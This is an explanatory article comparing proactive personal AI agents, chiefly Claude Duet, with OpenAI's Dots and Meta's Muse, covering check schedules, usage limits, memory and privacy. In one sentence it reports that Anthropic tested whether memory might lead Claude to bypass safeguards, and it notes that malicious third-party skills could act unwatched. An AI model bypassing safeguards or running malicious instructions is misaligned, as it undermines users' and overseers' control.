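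In another of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks whether the shop matches prices, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Few people would think to set up a task for this. It is also an easy case for proactivity, since the user could get $300 back and loses only the time it takes to read one message.

The three companies also earn money in different ways, which may affect how often their agents message users without being asked. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would then earn money when an unrequested suggestion led to a purchase, while a false alarm would mainly annoy the user. Duet's subscribers pay a flat price however often it checks their accounts, so Anthropic has more reason to limit checks and messages. The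 risk with Duet is therefore that it checks too seldom and misses things. There is no evidence yet that either company has set its agent's threshold with this in mind.

OpenAI tested Dots with some subscribers to Plus, its cheaper plan, in November and opened them to Plus users worldwide on 2 December. Plus costs $20 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said at the launch of Dots that people should expect a product for billions of users someday.

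### What Meta's figures say about demand

Meta has published the only sizeable adoption figures for the three agents. Shao reported that Zuckerberg said on an earnings call on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. That is roughly 2.5 million people a day.

These numbers are large for a new kind of product, and they show that many people are willing to try a personal agent. But setting one up is free, and Zuckerberg had promoted Muse heavily. The figures also cover only the first weeks, when some people are still using it out of curiosity.

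The daily share could reflect very different habits. About a quarter of the 10 million people who tried Muse would be active on any given day if 2.5 million used it daily and the rest had dropped it, or if all 10 million used it every fourth day.

Neither figure separates the messages people send to Muse from the ones Muse sends unprompted. Someone who asks it to book a flight counts as a user that day, as they would with a prompt-driven assistant. All 2.5 million users could be making requests and ignoring every suggestion, or they could be opening the app mainly because Muse had written to them.

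Daily use is an odd measure of a proactive agent. An agent that watches a bill for a month and finds nothing wrong has done its job, but it looks abandoned if the user never opens the app. A company could also raise daily use by sending more notifications, including needless ones. Outsiders could tell whether people want unprompted messages only if Meta published how many of them users act on and how many users turn them off.

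On 23 October, CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* described Muse and Dots as already popular with consumers. This is plausible for Muse but less so for Dots, which had been out for less than four weeks and was available on personal accounts only with the $100 plan.

### How much of Duet was new

Nearly all of Duet's parts existed by October 2026. Pulse and CC had sent daily briefings, ChatGPT's monitoring tasks had checked for changes and sent notifications only when there was something worth reporting, and OpenClaw had checked for work on a timer. Anthropic had built the continuous thread in March and, in July, the ability to work while all of a user's devices are off. Duet also carries over the memories, skills and connectors users have already set up in Claude.

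In its announcement, Anthropic presents much of Duet's security as carried over from the company's earlier agents, including how Duet handles passwords and the program that screens its actions. Anthropic describes one safeguard as new, a classifier that checks messages for leaks of sensitive information.

Even the idea of writing to people during the day was over a year old. When OpenAI released Pulse, it said it was exploring how to deliver work at the right moments, such as a quick check before a meeting. Muse and Dots then did much of this before Duet.

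In September, a Claude subscriber could have imitated the morning brief fairly well with one scheduled task that read their email and calendar at six each morning and listed what mattered. Monitoring during the rest of the day would have been harder to imitate. The subscriber could have scheduled more tasks, but would have had to decide what each should look for and when it should not send an alert.

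With Duet, individual Claude users no longer had to write those instructions. Once they connect their accounts, it sends the brief and looks for problems by default. Claude Tag had already done some of this for teams on Slack, but it followed a team's channels rather than one person's email, calendar and invoices.

This is a small technical change, but it could greatly affect what the assistant catches. A café owner who has forgotten about a health permit won't schedule a task to watch for it. The default also removes some protection against false alarms. Someone who sets up a task to watch three suppliers has already told Claude that those suppliers matter, while Duet has to infer that from everything in the accounts.

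## The morning brief and the checks every few hours

Once a user connects their accounts, Duet follows much the same routine every day. Anthropic has described what this routine produces in more detail than how it runs.

### A day with Duet

Before the brief, Duet looks through the user's email, calendar and other connected apps. Vonk (2026) points out in *I can't try Claude Duet yet, so I'm building my own* that Duet can't see anything else. If a café owner agrees a delivery date over the phone, or keeps the payroll in a program without a connector, the brief will leave out that information and give no sign that anything is missing.

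Duet then ranks the items, mostly by the model's judgement, and chooses a handful. In Anthropic's sample, each item is two or three short sentences, which usually cover what has happened and what Duet has done about it.

Anthropic's product page lists the steps in the order brief, drafts, quiet. In the sample, though, Duet drafts refunds and summarises a contract before the brief arrives, and at 5:52 a.m. it finishes the notes for an investor meeting. Doing this work first lets the owner approve a refund over breakfast without having to ask for a draft, but it also uses some of the subscriber's allowance on drafts the owner may not want.

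After the brief, Duet rechecks the accounts in the background every few hours. In Shao's example, Duet finds an unpaid invoice during a check and drafts a reminder to the customer. It then has to decide whether to message the user now, wait for the next brief, or say nothing. It can also put off the decision until the next check, which makes sense if the customer often pays a day late.

Duet also sends messages unrelated to these checks when it has finished a task or needs a decision to continue one. According to Vonk, the app shows running tasks in one tab and finished work in another, and only the user can mark a task as done. So if the user settles something in person, Duet may keep treating it as open until the user tells it otherwise.

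### Anthropic's sample brief

The sample brief is a marketing example in which Anthropic wrote both the café chain's problems and Duet's handling of them. It is good evidence of what the company is aiming for, but it doesn't measure how often Duet achieves it. The new Chicago café opens on 14 November, 26 days after the brief, so the brief is from Monday 19 October.

| Item | What Duet noticed | What it prepared | What it left to the owner |
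|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Jenn, a job candidate, has another offer that expires at 6 p.m. | Interview times that day for all three finalists, with invitations | Approving the invitations, interviewing and choosing |
| Northfield | The company wants changes to a $410,000 renewal, including 60 days to pay | A summary of the changes | Deciding whether to accept them |
| Chicago café | The café needs a health permit before it opens | The county's form, filled in | Approving the form and the $640 fee |
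| Investors | Harbor Ventures meets on Thursday at 10 | A slide deck with third-quarter figures, and answers to likely questions | Reviewing two slides and signing off board minutes |
| Customers | Customers received 27 wrong delivery orders over the weekend, 19 of them from Valencia | Draft refunds | Approving the refunds and finding out what went wrong |

The hiring item shows how a very short brief can mislead. Duet writes that all three finalists "are booked for today" and that the invitations are ready. An owner in a hurry could think the candidates have agreed to come. But Duet asks before it sends messages, so the invitations are probably still waiting for approval, and Jenn may not have heard anything. If the owner reads "booked" and moves on, the company could lose the candidate even though Duet noticed the deadline in time.

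The Northfield item leaves a business decision to the owner. Suppose Northfield is a customer that buys $410,000 of coffee evenly over the year and currently pays within 30 days. If the café chain gave it 60 days, Northfield would owe about $34,000 more at any given time (410,000 × 30/365). That might be a serious problem unless the company is about to raise money from investors. The owner also has to either read the contract or trust that the summary covers every change that matters.

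For the Chicago opening, Duet built a checklist of 41 items from the company's last two openings. It counts 33 as done or on track, is watching seven, and raises only the permit with the owner. The checklist is probably the most impressive part of the sample, because nobody had to tell Duet that a new café needs a permit.

The example also contains what looks like a mistake. After the owner pays the fee, Duet asks the county to inspect the café on 6 or 7 November. It then mentions, as a minor matter, that the espresso machine is delayed to 10 November. Health inspectors often want to see a café's equipment in place before it opens. If this county does, the inspection is several days too early, and the delay is the most important news in the conversation. Duet would have had to compare two dates on its own checklist to notice this. Anthropic may not have thought about it when writing the example,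 but real briefs will contain many conflicts of this kind.

The payment request for the permit also has a time limit, and the sample shows it with eight minutes left. Duet presumably creates the request once the owner is reading about the permit, since otherwise it would have expired for an owner who opened the brief an hour late.

For the investor meeting, Duet has put 23 of 26 documents in the data room, a shared folder where investors can examine a company's records. It offers to fetch two of the missing three, the lease and the list of shareholders, and does so when the owner agrees. The third, the board minutes, needs the owner's approval first. Duet has also read the biographies of Harbor's six partners and looked at their last three investments in consumer companies. This research would take a person much longer than the two minutes needed to read Duet's notes.

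The count of wrong orders may be more useful to the owner than the drafted refunds. Valencia, presumably one of the chain's cafés, accounts for 70% of the wrong orders. The owner should probably call its manager before the next weekend, though Duet only gives the figure and doesn't suggest the call.

Only Jenn's deadline falls on the day of the brief. The other four items could have waited until Tuesday without much harm. All five were in the accounts by morning, so the brief is an easy test of timing. The periodic checks are a harder test because they have to catch whatever arrives later.

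### How long an email waits

Duet checks the accounts every few hours, so it won't read a new email until the next check, however urgent the email is. Anthropic says Duet doesn't check continually because that would use up subscribers' limits much faster.

"Always-on" is a slightly confusing name for a product that checks the inbox every few hours. *Every's "Always-on" Claude Duet Label Meets a Metered Every-Few-Hours Interval* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) compared 15 launch reports and found that the publication Every used the term in its headline, while five other outlets reported checks every few hours. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) uses the term for agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. By that definition, both descriptions can be right, because an always-on agent can go for hours without looking at the inbox.

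Anthropic gives no exact interval between checks. If Duet checks every $T$ hours, it makes $24/T$ checks a day. If an email is equally likely to arrive at any moment, its wait for the next check is equally likely to be anything from zero to $T$ hours, with an average of $T/2$ hours.

| Time between checks | Checks a day | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
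| 1 hour | 24 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 3 hours | 8 | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 6 hours | 4 | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 | 12 hours | 24 hours |

The average wait multiplied by the number of checks is always 12 hours, because

$$\frac{T}{2} \times \frac{24}{T} = 12.$$

Halving the average wait doubles the number of checks, so each added check saves less time. Checking every hour instead of every three hours takes 16 more checks a day and shortens the average wait by an hour. Checking every 30 minutes instead of every hour takes another 24 checks and shortens it by only 15 minutes.

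The last row of the table describes an assistant that only sends a daily brief, as ChatGPT Pulse did. Checking every three hours instead cuts the average wait from 12 hours to 1.5 and takes seven more checks a day. Most of the benefit of monitoring comes from these first few checks, which is a good argument for Anthropic's choice.

Meta's Muse checks email and documents much more often, about every 30 minutes, according to DoNews' *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班*. Muse is free for most uses, so Meta pays for most of these checks. Duet's checks use up an allowance that the subscriber has paid for and may want for something else.

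### When an offer expires between two checks

An average wait of 1.5 hours would be harmless for nearly all email, but too long for the few messages that lose their value sooner.

Suppose Duet checks at noon, 3 p.m. and 6 p.m., and Jenn writes at 3:10 p.m. to say that the other company wants an answer to its offer by 6 p.m. Duet finds the email as the offer expires, so the owner hears too late, however good Duet's judgement is. *Claude Duet looks like an inbox with a conscience* (claudenews, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges Duet can miss things that arrive between checks.

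How often this happens depends on how long a message stays useful. If it is useful for $L$ hours and $L$ is shorter than $T$, the chance that no check falls within that time is

$$1 - \frac{L}{T}.$$

With checks every three hours, Duet would be too late for two-thirds of one-hour offers and one-third of two-hour offers. It would always find an offer in time if the offer lasted longer than three hours.

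The owner also needs time to act on the email. Jenn's email leaves two hours and 50 minutes, so if the owner needs two hours to hold an interview and make an offer, Duet has to find it within the first 50 minutes. If an email like this arrives at a random moment, the chance that checks every three hours find it too late is 1 − 50/180, or 72%. With hourly checks the chance would be 17%, and with checks every 30 minutes it would be zero.

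Duet could shorten the daytime wait without making more checks by running them only between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. Eight checks spread over 24 hours are three hours apart. Over those 16 hours they would be two hours apart, which would cut the average daytime wait from 90 minutes to 60. Emails that arrive at night can usually wait for the morning brief. Duet could also check more often on a day when it has already found something that expires at 6 p.m. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Duet does either.

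The delay also has some benefits. If a supplier asks a question at 12:20 and the café's manager answers it at 1:15, an assistant that reads everything immediately might bother the owner at 12:21. One that checks at 3 p.m. will see that the manager has already answered. Checking every three hours also limits Duet to at most three or four interruptions in a working day, provided it puts everything it finds in each check into one message. Fitz and colleagues found that people were least stressed when their phone notifications arrived three times a day, which is close to this schedule.

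The comparison holds only for people who turn off their other notifications. Someone whose phone still buzzes for every email gets Duet's messages as well. They will probably see Jenn's email anyway, so the delay does little harm, but Duet is also less useful to them. Someone who has stopped checking the inbox because Duet is watching it gets fewer interruptions, but is fully exposed to the delay when something arrives at 3:10.

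### What the checks use up

Each check uses some of the limit that Duet shares with the user's own chats, and the work that follows a check can use much more. EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026) explains that the model needs more rounds of work for demanding tasks.

Anthropic doesn't give a figure for how much a check uses, but tripling the number of checks probably wouldn't triple the cost. Each check has a fixed part, in which the model reads its instructions and whatever it needs to know about the user, and a variable part, in which it reads new items. The model has to read each new email once, however many checks there are. If $F$ is the fixed use per check, $v$ the use per new item and $N$ the number of new items in a day, then

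$$\text{daily use} = \frac{24}{T}F + Nv.$$

Suppose a check uses 10 units before it reads anything new, each email uses 1 unit, and 60 emails arrive in a day. Checking every three hours uses 80 + 60 = 140 units a day. Checking every hour uses 240 + 60 = 300 units, a little over twice as much. For someone who gets only five emails a day, the totals are 85 and 245 units, so hourly checks use nearly three times as much. Frequent checks are therefore least worthwhile for people with quiet inboxes, because almost all of their usage goes to checks that find nothing.

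The fixed part may grow as Duet's single continuous conversation gets longer. On a help page for the government edition of Claude, Anthropic says that Claude rereads the conversation each time the user sends a message, so long conversations use up the allowance faster. It recommends starting a new conversation for unrelated work, and warns that the first message after a break in a long conversation can use much more of the allowance than usual.

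This advice is hard to apply to Duet, because people are supposed to keep using one thread for everything, and checks that run hours apart always come after a break. If the checks run inside that thread, they could be quite expensive. Anthropic has ways to limit the cost. Since November 2025, Claude has summarised the earlier part of a chat when it nears the maximum length. Vonk also describes channels in Duet, which are separate threads for different topics that share one memory. If an owner keeps the Chicago opening in its own channel, Duet may not have to reread it to answer a question about refunds.

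The shared limit creates a risk however often the checks run. Suppose the owner spends the morning building a sales forecast with Claude and reaches the limit at 2 p.m. If the checks also stop, Duet will be silent until the limit resets, and the owner won't know whether monitoring has stopped or there is nothing to report. A simple notice that monitoring has paused would solve this. The risk is greater for Pro subscribers than for Max subscribers because the same checks use a larger share of their smaller allowance.

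### What users can change

Users control what Duet watches mainly by choosing which accounts to connect, but disconnecting an account also stops Duet from using it for other tasks. If an owner who is tired of hearing about invoices disconnects QuickBooks, for example, Duet can't draft payment reminders or use QuickBooks data in a sales forecast. Apps already connected to Claude carry over, so Duet may begin by watching accounts that the user connected months ago for a single question.

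Users can also tell Duet what they want in ordinary language. The owner could ask it to ignore newsletters, to treat anything from Northfield as urgent, or to hold everything except emergencies until the lunch rush is over. This is much more flexible than a settings menu, but it works only as well as the model remembers and interprets the request. In the last example, Duet still has to decide what counts as an emergency, which is nearly the same decision it had to make before the request.

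Anthropic says the brief arrives "each morning" and the checks run every few hours, but it does not say whether users can set either schedule. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks offer more control because users choose the schedule.

Claude itself has had an optional quiet hours setting since July, according to Anthropic's release notes. Anthropic released it with break reminders and a monthly usage recap, three months before Duet existed, so it was probably meant for people who want to spend less time chatting. It would be an obvious place to control Duet's messages too.

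Whatever controls Anthropic offers, users can silence the phone app in the phone's own settings. This prevents interruptions during a meeting but adds to the delay. If Duet finds an email after 90 minutes and the user looks at the phone an hour later, the email has waited two and a half hours. Silencing the app holds back all its notifications, so an alert about Jenn's deadline is delayed along with one about a finished slide deck.

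People who want more control can build something similar. Vonk, who lives in the Netherlands and couldn't join the preview, set out on 27 October to recreate Duet from Claude's existing features. Vonk already had a daily scan that made at most three suggestions, but it didn't cover email or calendar. For the checks, Vonk planned to use scheduled tasks, which give complete control over timing but require writing rules in advance for what deserves a message.

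### The rollout and the first accounts from users

Duet was available in preview in five countries by the start of December 2026. Anthropic added the last four on 25 November. Its release notes have no entry for Duet between the launch and mid-November.

Anthropic hasn't given a number of users or a general release date. Shao suggests that a shortage of computing power could limit how quickly the company admits people, since it acknowledged in April that rapid growth had strained its systems. Anthropic hasn't linked the waitlist to a shortage, but a product that runs several times a day for every subscriber, whether or not they use it, would be expensive to open to everybody at once.

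Few people have published accounts of using Duet. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated site that compares news coverage, counted two hands-on reviews among the launch reports it examined on 22 October. Both considered whether an agent has to nudge the user to count as proactive. This may mean Duet sent the reviewers few unprompted messages, though reviews published within a day of a launch can't cover many checks unless the reviewers had early access.

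Reviewers would also have to check their inboxes afterwards to tell whether Duet had missed a message or there was nothing to report. Much of the other early commentary comes from people who hadn't used the app, including Vonk and claudenews, so it is better evidence about Duet's advertised features than about its judgement.

A preview user could test the checks by having a friend send 20 plainly urgent emails at random times over a week or two and noting when Duet mentioned each one. Emails that Duet left for the next brief or never mentioned would count as misses. The delays for the rest would help estimate the time between checks, which Anthropic hasn't published. If Duet reported all 20 as soon as it found them, the longest delay would average 20/21 of that time, so a longest delay of two hours and 50 minutes would suggest that Duet checks about every three hours.

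## What Duet knows about the user: memory, skills and chat history

An email alone rarely shows how much it matters. Whether a late payment belongs in the brief depends on who the customer is, what the company normally does about late payments and whether the owner is already dealing with it. Duet can get a lot of this information from what the user has told Claude before.

### What carries over from the Claude app

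Anthropic advertises that a user's memory, skills and apps are available in Duet "from the first message". Memory is the facts about the user that Claude saves and reuses in later conversations, such as who supplies the cafés' milk. A skill is a saved set of instructions and files for a procedure Claude can repeat, such as how the company closes its books each month.

Duet can also search the user's past chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a single setting controls this for both Duet and the rest of Claude, so a user can't turn it off for Duet alone.

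Duet's single thread adds a record of what Duet has already reported and how the user responded. In Anthropic's sample, the owner replies "Pull them" when Duet offers to fetch two missing documents, and later "Much" when it asks whether a revised slide is better, replies that make sense only in a continuing conversation. The thread should also help Duet avoid repeating itself. If the owner says on Monday that the Northfield contract can wait until Friday, Tuesday's brief can leave it out.

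This gets less reliable as the thread grows, because Claude summarises the older parts of long chats. For example, it could shorten "wait until Friday unless Northfield calls" to "wait until Friday".

### How Claude's memory changed

The programmer Simon Willison found that in September 2025, Claude's memory for individual subscribers consisted only of two tools, one that searched past chats and one that fetched recent ones. Users could see in the conversation when Claude used them. Willison, who had earlier complained about the "dossier" that ChatGPT kept on its users, liked this openness.

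That same month, Anthropic gave Team and Enterprise customers a single stored summary of each user's chats, and in October it began extending this to individual subscribers, first on Max and then on Pro. Claude wrote the summary, updated it every 24 hours and used it as background for new conversations.

On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate, categorised entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. If the owner mentions at 9 a.m. that a deadline has moved, a chat at 9:30 can use the new date. With the daily summary, Claude might have used the old date until the next day. Because Duet checks accounts every few hours, several checks could have relied on that outdated date.

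The next update, on 25 August, made chat and Cowork share one memory, provided Cowork ran in the cloud. Vonk (2026), in *One memory for chat and Cowork*, describes having to tell Cowork which two brands to keep apart after explaining it in chat. The update also added a list, organized by topic, of everything Claude remembers, so that users could read, edit or delete each item. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which the user can correct once for all later conversations.

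Since the same update, Claude by default doesn't store information about sensitive topics such as health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. Users can opt in, for example to avoid repeatedly explaining an allergy, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such information. Claude won't save some information even if the user asks, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

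### One late invoice, with and without each source

Duet gets facts and preferences from memory, procedures from skills, and unfinished matters from chat history. An invented example shows how much each can change the brief.

Suppose the café chain sells coffee to the Larkfield Hotel. On Monday 19 October, QuickBooks shows that the hotel owes $6,200 and is 18 days late. Claude also has the following:

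- **Memory:** the hotel pays its suppliers on the last Friday of each month, which is 30 October.
- **A skill:** under the company's procedure for late invoices, deliveries stop after 21 days, which is this Thursday.
- **Chat history:** on 8 October, the owner told Claude that the hotel disputed $800 of the bill. Claude drafted a corrected invoice, which the owner never sent.

The places in this table are what a sensible assistant might choose. They don't come from a test of Duet.

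| What Duet can use | Place in the brief | What it would prepare |
|---|---|---|
| QuickBooks only | Fourth | A polite reminder |
| QuickBooks and memory | Left out | Nothing, because the hotel should pay on 30 October |
| QuickBooks and the skill | Second | A warning to the hotel that deliveries stop on Thursday |
| QuickBooks and chat history | Third | The corrected invoice |
| All of these | First | The corrected invoice, and a question about whether to continue deliveries |

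With only one of the three sources, Duet can do worse than with none. From memory alone, Duet may conclude that the owner can ignore the invoice, when the hotel is probably waiting for a corrected one. With only the skill, Duet drafts a threat to a customer who is waiting for the café chain to fix its own mistake. The owner might catch this before approving the message, but only by remembering a conversation from 11 days earlier.

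Chat history makes the largest difference here because it shows that the owner has to take the next step, but it doesn't show how urgent that step is. Duet needs memory to know that a corrected invoice sent in early November would probably have to wait until 27 November for payment, and it needs the skill to know that deliveries are about to stop.

Chat history may also be the easiest source to overlook. A user who asks about "our conversation about the hotel" gives Claude a topic to search for. A periodic check has no such request, so Duet has to infer that an old chat might matter before looking for it. Searching chat history for every late invoice and unanswered email would find more relevant chats, but it would also use more of the subscriber's limit.

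From an ordinary chat, Claude can't search chats inside projects, which are separate workspaces for particular pieces of work. If the same limit applies to Duet and the owner discussed the dispute in a project called "Wholesale", a search wouldn't find that conversation. Claude may also have saved the dispute to memory, but a short entry probably wouldn't include the corrected invoice.

Users usually set up skills deliberately, so a skill is less likely than a memory entry to contain something Claude misunderstood, but it can become outdated if a company changes its procedure and nobody updates the skill. Skills can also come from other people. Anthropic has offered a directory of partners' skills since December 2025, and in August it gave Enterprise customers a scanner that checks third-party skills for malicious content. A bad skill could do more harm in Duet than in an ordinary chat, because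 Duet may be using it while nobody is watching.

### When the context is out of date, wrong or missing

Memory is correct only if somebody keeps it correct. Suppose Claude has stored 100 facts about the business, and 2% of those that are still true go out of date each month without the user mentioning it. (These rates are illustrative.) After six months, 0.98⁶, or about 89%, are still true, so about 11 are wrong. If a decision depends on three of the facts, the chance that all three are still true is

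$$0.98^{6 \times 3} \approx 70\%.$$

So in nearly a third of such decisions, Duet would use at least one outdated fact. Many of these errors wouldn't change the ranking, but the risk grows with the number of stored facts Duet combines.

An outdated reassurance in Claude's memory is more dangerous than an outdated warning, because the user never sees what the reassurance keeps out of the brief. Suppose the Larkfield Hotel gets a new owner who is short of cash, but memory still has it paying on the last Friday of the month. Duet leaves the hotel's invoices out of the brief, and the café chain keeps delivering coffee it may never be paid for. If memory instead had the hotel down as a bad payer long after it had become reliable, the invoice would appear in the brief and the user could correct Duet in one sentence.

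Duet could avoid some of these errors by checking the source again. For example, QuickBooks has the hotel's actual payment dates, which are better evidence than a remembered habit. But Duet can't recheck facts that exist only in memory, such as the owner's wish to handle a particular customer personally.

Memory can also be wrong from the start. If Northfield writes "as agreed, we'll pay within 60 days" when the owner has agreed to nothing, Duet could save the claim as a fact and use it in later drafts. A saved mistake applies to every later conversation, just as Anthropic says a correction does.

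According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025), Anthropic said its early tests checked whether memory would reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or lead it to try to bypass safeguards. Memory could pass these tests and still contain a factual error, such as the wrong payment terms for Northfield.

Some context is missing from memory because Anthropic or the user chose to keep it out. Memory leaves out health information by default, so if a user tells Claude about surgery planned for next month, Duet might still propose investor meetings for the week of recovery, unless the calendar shows that the user is away. Keeping health information out of storage is a good enough reason to accept that risk, but users may not realise the risk exists. Memory also lacks anything the user said in an incognito chat (a temporary one that Claude doesn't save) or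 while Cowork was running on their own computer.

### What Duet keeps, and for how long

Pogorelec reports that Duet uses conversation history and memory until the user deletes the history or resets the memory. An individual subscriber's entries have no fixed expiry date. Most ways of removing information leave some of it behind.

| What the user does | What stops or disappears | What stays |
|---|---|---|
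| Disconnects an app | New access, for both Claude and Duet | Information from the app that is already in memory |
| Deletes a chat | The chat | Memory entries Claude made from it |
| Deletes a topic from memory | That topic | The chats it came from |
| Pauses memory | Use of existing entries and saving of new ones | The existing entries |
| Resets memory | All entries, including those for projects | Past chats |
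| Deletes the account | All stored information | Nothing |

The first row matters most for Duet. If an owner connects a mailbox for a week and then disconnects it, Duet stops reading new mail, but what Claude learned from the old mail can still influence the brief. To remove that too, the owner has to find and delete the relevant topics in memory, or reset everything.

When a user deletes a chat, the memory entries Claude made from it now remain. Under the earlier daily summary, Claude also removed a deleted chat from memory, usually within a day. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Gedächtnis*, considers this change the most important detail for people who work with client data and notes that Anthropic put it in the help centre but left it out of the announcement. A client's name, the price in an offer or an unannounced staff change may still be in memory after someone who has shared too much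 deletes the chat and naturally assumes the problem is solved.

This also strengthens a criticism in The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, that saving during a chat removes the pause at the end when users might decide the conversation isn't worth keeping. Claude's old summary was automatic too, but users could undo it by deleting the chat.

Users can prevent the problem by turning memory off for a single chat, but they have to do it before the first message. This is awkward in Duet because people are supposed to keep using the same thread and can't always predict when something confidential will come up.

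Users who pause memory after noticing a mistake may have to turn it back on to delete the incorrect entry. At the end of August, Anthropic told users they could delete individual memories at any time, but by late November it said they could do so only while memory was on.

Organisations can set a retention period for chats. For organisations on the newest version of Claude, it also applies to most memory, and Claude deletes any entry that hasn't been updated within that period. This removes some stale facts, but also facts that are still true and haven't come up, such as a customer's payment habits, which may not change for years.

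### One system for mail, calendar and past chats

People tell different things to a colleague, a client and a chatbot, and Duet can combine them. The privacy objection is that information shared for one purpose can affect work done for another. Vonk objects that what a user says once now carries over into work the user never reads. Vonk was writing about Cowork, where the user hands over each task. Duet can also start work without being asked, so the user may not know there was a task that could use the information.

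The harm can occur without a leak. Gonzalez (2026), in *Claude’s memory is like the movie “Memento”, and that’s a good thing*, tells of a friend who, for reasons other than privacy, wanted memory to stay within each project. He didn't want a machine to remind him of something he had written years ago in a completely different context.

Other people have a stronger complaint than the user does. Jenn, the job candidate in Anthropic's sample, emailed a café owner about an interview. She didn't choose to have an AI system compare her email with the owner's calendar and past chats, and she has no settings page where she can delete what it remembers.

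Anthropic mainly answers that users are in control. They can read, correct or delete every topic in memory, or turn memory off, and Claude stores sensitive topics only if they opt in. Duet also checks outgoing messages for private information. These are real protections, and Cornelißen finds much of the design better than expected, despite the criticism about deleted chats. Users can also check a list they can read far more easily than a hidden profile.

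But the protection for sensitive topics covers religion and health, not the price offered to a client or a plan to dismiss a manager, which can be just as damaging in the wrong document. It also limits only what Claude stores, so Duet can still read an email about someone's illness in a connected mailbox.

The separation between projects has also weakened. When Anthropic extended memory to individual subscribers in October 2025, it promised that "Product roadmaps stay separate from creative writing", according to Axios. At the end of August 2026, each project still had a separate memory. By late November, Claude could use a project's memory in chats outside it, and users had to turn off a setting for that project to keep it fully separate.

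Anthropic's Personal Finance feature, released in November, lets users link their bank accounts to Claude. By default, once Claude has used those accounts in a chat, it is designed not to save anything from that chat to memory or search it later. Anthropic could offer the same choice for a mailbox, so that Duet could read the mail without remembering it. Duet would then have to work out the hotel's payment habits each time, which would use more of the subscriber's limit but keep Duet from relying on an old memory entry.

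## How Duet decides what needs attention

Duet has to decide whether what it knows about a customer or a deadline warrants a message to the user. Anthropic leaves this to the judgement of Claude Opus 5.5, which it credits with making the app so helpful. The company built Duet to work out which items need the user's attention, which can wait, and when to ask before going ahead.

In the sample brief, Duet judges that the job candidate's deadline needs the owner that day and that the espresso machine's delay can wait. Both are decisions about what needs the owner's attention. Whether Duet has to check before acting depends on permission, so it can be certain that a health permit matters and still have to ask before paying for it.

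Anthropic hasn't published how often Duet sends needless messages or fails to send necessary ones. It also hasn't explained what instructions the model gets about when to speak, whether the model estimates a probability or answers yes or no, or whether a cheaper model sorts the mail first. So subscribers can't tell whether Duet is more likely to send a needless message or miss a necessary one. Error rates probably vary a lot between users, which is a fair reason not to advertise a single figure. Anthropic could still report how Duet does on a set of invented inboxes.

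### The failures Anthropic expects

According to Dotson, Anthropic warns that the preview version may misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent. Duet can make one mistake without the other. It would misread a thread if it treated a contract as signed when Northfield had only written that it would sign once both sides agreed on payment terms. It would misjudge urgency if it understood the email but saved it for the next morning, even though Northfield's board was meeting at four on the day the email arrived.

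TecStudio's *Claude Duet conecta apps de trabalho, mas às vezes erra o tom* (2026) describes a week-long test by The Verge in which Duet pressed a reporter about an article that still needed editing, although it was early and the piece had no firm deadline. Duet had missed an indication in an email that a link would follow once the article came out, which seems to be why it pressed the reporter. TecStudio adds that Anthropic is still testing Duet's judgement about when to send messages.

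Duet also treats personal errands, such as booking tickets, as less urgent than work. In Horvitz's threshold formula, this is like assuming that missing an errand does less harm. Lowering the harm of a miss from 9 to 3 in the earlier example would raise the threshold for interrupting from 10% to 25%.

Leaving out personal matters suits people who don't want to hear about concert tickets at work, but a passport that expires before a family trip can cost as much as a late invoice. Personal matters and work also overlap. When the café owner flies to Chicago for the opening, booking the flight is both a personal errand and work.

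### Claude Tag's rule for staying silent

Anthropic has explained much more about how Claude Tag, its agent for Slack, decides what needs attention. Until August 2026, a small classifier looked at each new message on its own and decided whether Claude should act. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) uses an example to explain why the company removed it. One engineer, Priya, has a theory about a bug, and another, Devon, has the evidence to test it. Neither asks for help or has time to investigate. The classifier correctly does nothing about either message, but the two together show that the theory needs testing and nobody is doing it.

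Claude now uses context from the whole channel, its memory and any standing instructions to choose one of four actions. It can post a short answer that the channel doesn't already have, start longer work in a thread, pass the message to a task already under way, or say nothing.

Claude is supposed to say nothing about most messages in most channels. Anthropic holds that "An annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one". It grades Claude's choices against a rubric that includes how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it and whether someone else is better placed to respond. Even a correct and useful answer can therefore be a mistake if someone who knows more is about to reply.

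Anthropic says Claude is now "roughly 30% better" at deciding when to respond, but doesn't say what it measured. The share of correct decisions could have risen by 30% only if it started below 77%. In a channel where silence is right nine times out of ten, an agent that never spoke would be right 90% of the time, so the figure may instead refer to scores on the rubric or to a drop in errors. If errors fell by 30%, an agent that used to make ten wrong choices in 100 messages would now make seven. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were misses.

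Tag can also stay silent in a simpler way, by following a rule the user writes. Anthropic's *Set up routines* gives the example of a routine that checks a dashboard of technical alerts every two hours and posts only if something has changed. This works because an alert dashboard often stays the same between checks. An inbox changes all day, so Duet has to judge whether a change matters. The same guide advises users to name both the channels and the topic they want Claude to watch, but Duet usually has to work without a named topic.

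### How a Slack channel differs from an inbox

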